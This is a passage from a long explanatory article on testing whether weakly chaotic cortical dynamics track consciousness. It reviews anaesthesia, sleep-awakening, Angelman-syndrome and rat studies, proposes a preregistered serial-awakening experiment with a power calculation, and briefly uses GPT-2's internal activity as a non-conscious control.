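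A measure that changes equally under ketamine and propofol may therefore reflect responsiveness rather than experience. Neither the destabilisation that Eisen's team found under both drugs nor the stabilisation in the earlier macaque studies is a promising signature of lost experience, unless the ketamine in those experiments also abolished experience. Although the monkeys could not report whether they were dreaming, this is possible, because some of them also received a sedative, and Kordas reports that deeper ketamine anaesthesia makes brain activity slower and less complex.

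Measures of criticality do better. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* found that the complexity of one macaque's brain activity fell sharply under propofol but not under ketamine. The study also tested whether bursts of activity followed a relation expected at a critical point. If the number of bursts of size S falls as S^(−τ), and the number of duration T falls as T^(−α), then the average size of a burst should grow with its duration as T^γ, where

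γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1)

For example, τ = 1.5 and α = 2 give γ = 2, so bursts that last twice as long should be four times as large. Some signs of criticality, including this relation, persisted in all three states, even under propofol. Similar signs occur in cultured neurons and in turtle brains removed from the body, so criticality is unlikely to be sufficient for consciousness.

The most relevant study for the claim about chaos is by Charlotte Maschke and colleagues, who in 2024 compared people's resting EEG under propofol, xenon and ketamine. When people lost reported experience, their EEG moved away from both critical bursts and the edge of chaos. Under ketamine, people were just as unresponsive but still had experiences. The EEG measures also predicted individual PCI scores. Toker's studies of chaos lacked this kind of evidence, which supports the narrower claim that a conscious cortex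 stays close to the edge of chaos. The study was small, and it does not show that the waking cortex is on the chaotic side of that edge.

The ketamine comparison also has limits. People describe their experiences only after they wake, so a vivid dream might have occurred as the drug wore off rather than during the recording. Propofol impairs memory, so some people who report nothing may have had experiences and forgotten them. The drugs also act on different receptors, so a measure could differ between them for reasons unrelated to experience. In a trial with 160 healthy men, energy use in the thalamus showed whether someone was aware of their surroundings under propofol, dexmedetomidine and sevoflurane, but not under a form of ketamine.

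Researchers can avoid some of these problems by repeatedly waking people from sleep or from the same drug, then comparing recordings made before they reported an experience with recordings made before they reported none. According to Kordas, studies of this kind found that many supposed EEG markers of unconsciousness also reflected whether people were aware of their surroundings, and that none of the markers examined was specific to the presence or absence of experience.

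## Designing an experiment that separates the claim from its rivals

In the strongest version of the claim that researchers could test with existing methods, slow activity in the cortex is metastable and weakly chaotic, with λ slightly above zero, while a person is awake or dreaming. Consciousness would disappear when this activity shifted either towards the regular rhythm of a seizure or towards the stronger chaos that Toker's team found under propofol.

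If a change in either direction can count as support for the claim, researchers have to state before each experiment which direction they predict. They also have to compare conditions for which other theories make different predictions. Waking and propofol anaesthesia differ in so many ways that nearly every theory of consciousness can account for the contrast.

### What rival accounts predict

In the simplest rival model, brain activity is filtered noise, produced by a linear system that random inputs keep in motion, and λ is below zero. This model describes recordings rather than explaining consciousness, but an experiment has to rule it out to support a claim of chaos. Another possibility is that the conscious brain stays close to a critical point without ever becoming chaotic, in which case λ would be zero or slightly negative.

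Two of the best-known theories of consciousness do not mention λ. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes both. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The broadcast starts with "ignition", a sudden amplification of activity. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole. Phi measures this ability, and the theory's supporters expect it to be highest towards the back of the cortex.

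Phi is hard to test because, as Cofré and colleagues point out, researchers have proposed several ways to compute it and have not agreed on one. *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on non-human primates in which one approximation of phi followed changes in consciousness more reliably than the strength or entropy of brain activity did.

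The last rival is plain signal complexity, the measure behind the entropic brain hypothesis.

| Account | Recording compared with surrogates | λ during experience | Same sleep stage, experience compared with none | Response to a stronger stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chaos | Differs | Slightly above zero | K closer to its waking value | No simple rule |
| Noise-driven linear model | No difference | Below zero | Differs only if the spectrum does | Grows in proportion |
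| Criticality without chaos | May differ | Zero or just below | Closer to the critical point | Large even for weak stimuli, and slow to fade |
| Global workspace | Differs during ignition | No prediction | Wider broadcast, including the prefrontal cortex | Jumps when the stimulus reaches awareness |
| Integrated information | No prediction | No prediction | Higher phi, mainly at the back of the cortex | Widespread and varied |
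| Signal complexity | No prediction | No prediction | Higher Lempel–Ziv complexity | More varied |
| **Do the predictions differ?** | Yes, between the linear model and weak chaos | Yes, among the first three | Most expect a difference, but in different measures | Yes, between the linear model and the workspace |

The sign of λ best separates the first three accounts, but it is also the hardest to measure. Weak chaos and criticality without chaos may differ only in whether λ is 0.01 or −0.01, and no fixed value of K marks the boundary. Longer recordings and fitted models would help determine the sign.

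The last column allows an easier test. In a linear system, doubling the strength of a stimulus doubles the average response at every moment afterwards. If the workspace theory is right, a small increase in strength near the threshold of awareness should produce a large, late jump in the response. A jump or any other departure from proportionality would count against the linear model but would not show that the brain is chaotic.

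Some of these accounts could be true together. Ignition could happen in a weakly chaotic cortex, and Cofré and colleagues think that even the workspace and integrated information theories may make compatible predictions for human brains. Evidence of chaos would therefore not refute either theory. To show that chaos explains something they don't, an experiment would have to find cases where a measure of chaos tracks experience and their measures don't.

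### Brains in which the usual markers mislead

Slow waves usually accompany unconsciousness, so a measure of chaos might really be detecting slow waves. Researchers can check this in children with Angelman syndrome, a rare condition that usually results from a missing piece of chromosome 15. It causes severe developmental delay and large slow waves in the EEG even when the child is wide awake. Children with an extra copy of the same piece have Dup15q syndrome, in which the fast activity typical of waking can continue into deep sleep.

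Frohlich, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness across diverse regimes*, compared waking with non-REM sleep in 34 children with Angelman syndrome, 11 with Dup15q and 37 with neither. In nearly all the Angelman recordings, the strongest rhythm was between 2 and 4 Hz in both waking and sleep. Yet the children were clearly conscious when awake, and those who could not speak communicated in other ways, such as by gesture.

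The team looked for EEG features that were higher in a waking recording than in a sleeping one at least 90% of the time, or lower at least 90% of the time. Only measures of entropy, not the strength of particular rhythms, met this standard in all three groups. Some entropy measures worked better than others. In the Angelman group, Lempel–Ziv complexity differed between waking and sleep by only 0.42 standard deviations, too little for the team to include it in their classifier. Permutation entropy, computed for activity of roughly 2 to 5 Hz, differed by 1.56.

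If K tracks consciousness, then in these recordings it should differ between waking and sleep in the same direction in children with Angelman syndrome as in other children. If it only detects slow waves, its values in waking children with Angelman syndrome should resemble those seen in sleep. The comparison would still be imperfect, because some of the children may have been dreaming during the sleep recordings and nobody woke them to ask.

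In the experiments reported in *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, rats breathed enough sevoflurane for surgery while a probe delivered carbachol, which mimics acetylcholine, to either the prefrontal or the parietal cortex. Carbachol in the prefrontal cortex roused all ten rats that received it there. They turned upright or clearly tried to while still breathing the anaesthetic. Carbachol in the parietal cortex roused none of 11 rats.

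Fast activity remained as poorly coordinated across the cortex in the roused rats as under anaesthesia alone, so a rat can be awake without normal connectivity of this kind. Complexity in the frontal cortex fell from about 1.0 in waking to 0.70 under sevoflurane and returned to 1.0 in the rats that woke. But it also rose from 0.78 to 0.97 in the rats that received carbachol in the parietal cortex and never woke. Slow waves weakened in both groups.

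To do better than complexity, K would have to return to its waking value in the first group and stay near its anaesthetised value in the second. If K recovered in both groups, it would be tracking general EEG activation rather than wakefulness. A supporter could reply that the motionless rats were dreaming, which rats cannot report. The researchers also could not test whether those rats would respond to a stimulus, because the chamber was airtight.

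Waking behaviour does not guarantee experience either. Some people open their eyes and look around during parasomnias, episodes that begin in non-REM sleep. In *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, patients reported no experience after 19% of such episodes.

### Waking people repeatedly from the same sleep stage

People can at least say whether they were experiencing something, and sleep lets researchers ask them many times without using drugs. In *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013) sounded an alarm every 15 to 30 minutes during 44 nights with seven volunteers and asked what had last been on their minds. The volunteers could describe an experience after 82% of awakenings from REM sleep, 42% from N2 (a non-REM stage of medium depth) and 23% from N3, the deepest stage.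 N2 is a good stage for comparing experience with its absence because its split was the closest to even.

The nearest precedent is *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* (Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 99 reports from 27 volunteers after N2 sleep. Average complexity was 0.467 before reports of a remembered dream and 0.461 before reports of no experience, not a significant difference. Only ten reports were of no experience, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But the group's earlier study, *EEG Signal Diversity Varies With Sleep Stage and Aspects of Dream Experience* (2021), also found no difference between dreaming and not dreaming. According to the review *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity*, a study of people under propofol sedation found none either.

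These results count against signal complexity as a measure of experience. K, as a measure of chaos, may fail in the same way, because estimates of λ and complexity were almost interchangeable in the study of jhāna. The EEG does contain some relevant information, though. Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, could partly predict from it whether people would report an experience, in both REM and non-REM sleep.

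An experiment on chaos could work as follows:

1. **Awakenings.** Volunteers sleep in the laboratory while researchers record their EEG. An alarm wakes them only from N2, after at least five minutes in that stage and at least 20 minutes after the previous alarm. *EEG microstates of dreams* used the same minimum intervals.

2. **Reports.** The researcher asks what was last going through the volunteer's mind, and sorts the answers into an experience with content, an experience whose content the person has forgotten, and no experience. Volunteers who describe no content also say whether they are sure, as in *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*.

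3. **Measure.** The team computes K for slow activity in the last 30 seconds before the alarm and averages it over all electrodes. With a cut-off of 3.3 Hz, 30 seconds contain at most about 200 peaks and troughs. A longer stretch would give a more reliable K, but might begin before the experience did.

4. **Surrogates.** The team also computes K for 100 surrogates of each stretch and subtracts their average. If the difference between reports disappears after this step, the spectrum explains it, as the linear model predicts. Complexity and the strength of slow waves, computed from the same 30 seconds, show whether K adds anything to simpler measures.

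5. **Exclusions.** The team leaves out stretches with movement or a change of sleep stage, answers the volunteer was unsure of, and volunteers with fewer than five usable awakenings of each main kind. It keeps stretches that fail a test for determinism but reports how many there were.

6. **Matching.** In the study by Siclari and colleagues, reports of experience from N2 and N3 came later in the night than reports of none. The team therefore pairs awakenings from the same person at similar times of night. Otherwise, K might differ only because sleep changes towards morning.

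If this version of the claim is right, K should be higher before reports of no experience and closer to the person's waking value before reports of an experience, because N2 contains slow waves like those of anaesthesia, which are strongly chaotic in the model Toker's team used. The group that developed the model expects the opposite for natural sleep, since it thinks deeper sleep brings the cortex closer to order. A clearly lower K before reports of no experience would therefore refute this version of the claim, even if a supporter later described it as leaving the conscious regime in the other direction.

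### How many sleepers and how many awakenings

The effect size d is the average difference within a person, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a two-tailed test at the 5% level, the number of volunteers is approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)²/d² + 2

For d = 0.5, this gives 33.4, so the experiment needs 34 people. The margin of error on d is then about 0.35 either way, which allows three outcomes:

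- If d is above 0.35 in the predicted direction, the prediction succeeds.
- If d is below 0.15, the data rule out an effect of 0.5 and the prediction fails.
- If d is in between, the experiment is inconclusive.

If K has no connection with experience, the experiment has about an 80% chance of ending in a clear failure. Supporters could then say the true effect is smaller than 0.5, so they need to agree on this threshold beforehand. The threshold is reasonable because, if consciousness requires weak chaos, losing consciousness should change K a good deal.

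The calculation assumes several awakenings per person. Suppose the true difference in K averages 0.04 and varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the K of a single awakening has a random error of 0.1. With five awakenings of each kind, the standard deviation of the measured differences is

√(0.05² + 2 × 0.1²/5) ≈ 0.08

and d is about 0.5. With only one awakening of each kind, the standard deviation is 0.15 and d falls to 0.27, so the experiment would need about 112 people.

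Reports of no experience limit how quickly the data can be collected. They made up 22% of all reports in the study by Siclari and colleagues, so collecting five would take about 23 awakenings, or two to three nights at ten awakenings a night. At the 10% rate that Aamodt and colleagues found in N2, it would take 50 awakenings over five nights. *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* warns that repeated awakenings break up sleep and may change the dreams themselves. Adding nights may also affect the reports, since two of Siclari's seven volunteers reported fewer experiences on later consecutive nights.

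The most serious objection is that people forget dreams. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* argues that comparing reports of dreaming with reports of no dream can reveal only what precedes dream recall. If 30% of the "no experience" reports followed forgotten experiences, an effect of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.35, and the experiment would need 66 people instead of 34. A positive result would also be ambiguous, because K might vary with memory rather than experience.

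Reports of an experience with forgotten content can help separate experience from memory. They made up a third of all reports in Siclari's study, so they should be common. If K follows experience, its value before these reports should resemble its value before reports of vivid dreams. If K follows the ability to form memories, it should be closer to its value before reports of no experience. This comparison cannot identify people who have forgotten that they dreamed at all, but it makes an explanation based only on memory easier to reject.

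Even a clear success would not rule out criticality without chaos, because both accounts are compatible with a K closer to its waking value. It would count against the linear model, and also against signal complexity if complexity again failed to differ. Success would also provide little evidence about metastability. To test that, researchers could send a magnetic pulse into the cortex just before waking the sleeper and measure how quickly the response fades. *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness* shows that this is practical, since six people slept through such pulses over 29 nights and could be woken for questions up to 16 times a night.

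The same design works under light sedation. The review *Dreaming during anaesthesia* found only seven studies of brain activity during dreams under anaesthesia. In one of them, researchers repeatedly woke people from dexmedetomidine and propofol sedation and analysed the last 20 seconds before each awakening. A measure that tracked experience in both sleep and sedation would be much more convincing than one that did so in only one of them.

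### Lessons from a test of two rival theories

The study by Ferrante and colleagues is a good model for registering such an experiment. Supporters of workspace theory and of integrated information theory worked with neutral researchers to agree on the design, the predictions and what would count as failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* two years before the results appeared. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

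The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Some were scanned with fMRI, some were recorded with MEG, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. For fMRI and MEG, the teams adjusted their methods on one third of the data and used the rest for the final analysis.

Both theories failed an important test. Workspace theory predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and again when it vanished, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern in the main analysis. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but the synchrony was brief. Workspace theory did correctly predict that prefrontal activity would reveal whether someone was looking at a face or an object. Integrated information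 theory correctly predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture did, which happened at 25 of 657 electrodes there.

The failure to find responses to vanishing pictures in the prefrontal cortex is more informative than the failure to find lasting synchrony. The same analysis found such responses in visual areas, so it could have detected them in the prefrontal cortex, but only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for synchrony. An experiment on chaos needs similar proof that it could detect chaos. Before anyone sees the reports, the team should add EEG-like noise to 30-second signals from a weakly chaotic model and check that K can distinguish them from filtered noise.

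The choice of measure also mattered. The registered measure of synchrony, which compares the timing of waves, supported neither theory. An exploratory measure based on the strength of activity showed brief links with the prefrontal cortex at about the time workspace theory predicted. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the study's main lesson is about measurements rather than theories. That lesson applies even more to chaos, because K is only an indirect guide to λ. Supporters who would blame K for a negative result should say so in advance and propose a better measure.

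Ferrante and colleagues also acknowledge that a theorist can respond to bad results by changing where in the brain a theory applies while keeping its mathematical core. A supporter of the chaos claim could move it to another frequency, scale or region after each failure. Registration cannot prevent this, but it can record what supporters agreed to give up. The pass rules should also be strict. In the 2025 test, a theory could often pass by succeeding for only one of several features of a picture. If a test of chaos covered five frequency bands and counted success in any of them, it would produce a pass by chance about 23% of the time at the 5% level, assuming the bands were independent.

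Researchers could use existing data to choose the frequency cut-off and the length of the recording, then register both before testing new volunteers. They could use the database that Wong and colleagues describe, which is public and began with 2,643 awakenings from 505 people. The people who compute K should not know which report followed each recording. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* mentions a "dream catcher" experiment that separated data collection from analysis in this way.

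Everyone in the 2025 study was awake and saw every picture clearly, so it tested what people were conscious of rather than whether they were conscious. It also lacked recordings from single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test of the two theories in mice and non-human primates.

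### Artificial networks as controls

Measures developed for brains can also be applied to systems that few people consider conscious. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) treated the internal activity of GPT-2-medium, a small language model from 2019, as if it were an EEG. They recorded 128 internal signals while the model produced 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then calculated a single score from how much the synchrony between signals varied and how close the signals' long-range correlations were to values typical of a waking brain.

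The score was highest when the prompt called for reasoning (0.41) and lowest when it told the model to repeat a word or phrase (−0.58). It was also low when the researchers made the model's choice of words much more random (−0.19). This pattern looks like the contrast between a waking brain and one that is too orderly or too noisy, but the underlying differences were tiny. The variability of synchrony was 0.041 for reasoning and 0.039 for repetition, and only the comparison between reasoning and random output remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Ugail and Howard stress that the score does not measure experience.

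In a simulated recurrent network, whose units feed back on one another, a researcher can set λ slightly above zero by changing one number, the strength of the connections. Eisen's team used networks like this to test DeLASE. Like the motor-driven pendulum, such a network is a counterexample to the claim that chaos is sufficient for consciousness, unless one accepts that the network has experiences. Weak chaos in a brain recording is therefore not enough to show consciousness.

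### Questions to ask about a new paper

1. **Did experience change while other things stayed the same?** Comparing dreaming with dreamless sleep in one stage is more informative than comparing waking with anaesthesia.

2. **How did the researchers know what people experienced?** An immediate report is better than one given hours later, and both are better than assuming that an unresponsive person has no experience.

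3. **Which rival theory expected a different result?** If every rival expected the same result, it doesn't favour chaos, however small the p value.

4. **Does the measure of chaos do better than simpler measures?** The paper should compare it with complexity and slow-wave strength in the same recordings, as well as with surrogates.

5. **Could the method have given the opposite answer?** A claim of chaos needs a non-chaotic signal that the method classified correctly, and a claim of no chaos needs a chaotic one.

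6. **When did the researchers choose the analysis?** The registered plan should name the main measure, the direction of the effect and the result that would count as failure. Changes made after seeing the data may be sensible, but they need a new test.

7. **How many people or animals were there?** Thousands of electrodes and time windows from two monkeys are still data from two monkeys.

8. **Does the same signature appear where consciousness seems unlikely?** Useful comparisons include simulated networks, language models and brain tissue kept alive outside the body.

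9. **Does the conclusion match the measurement?** Slower recovery, higher complexity and closeness to a critical point can all occur without chaos.
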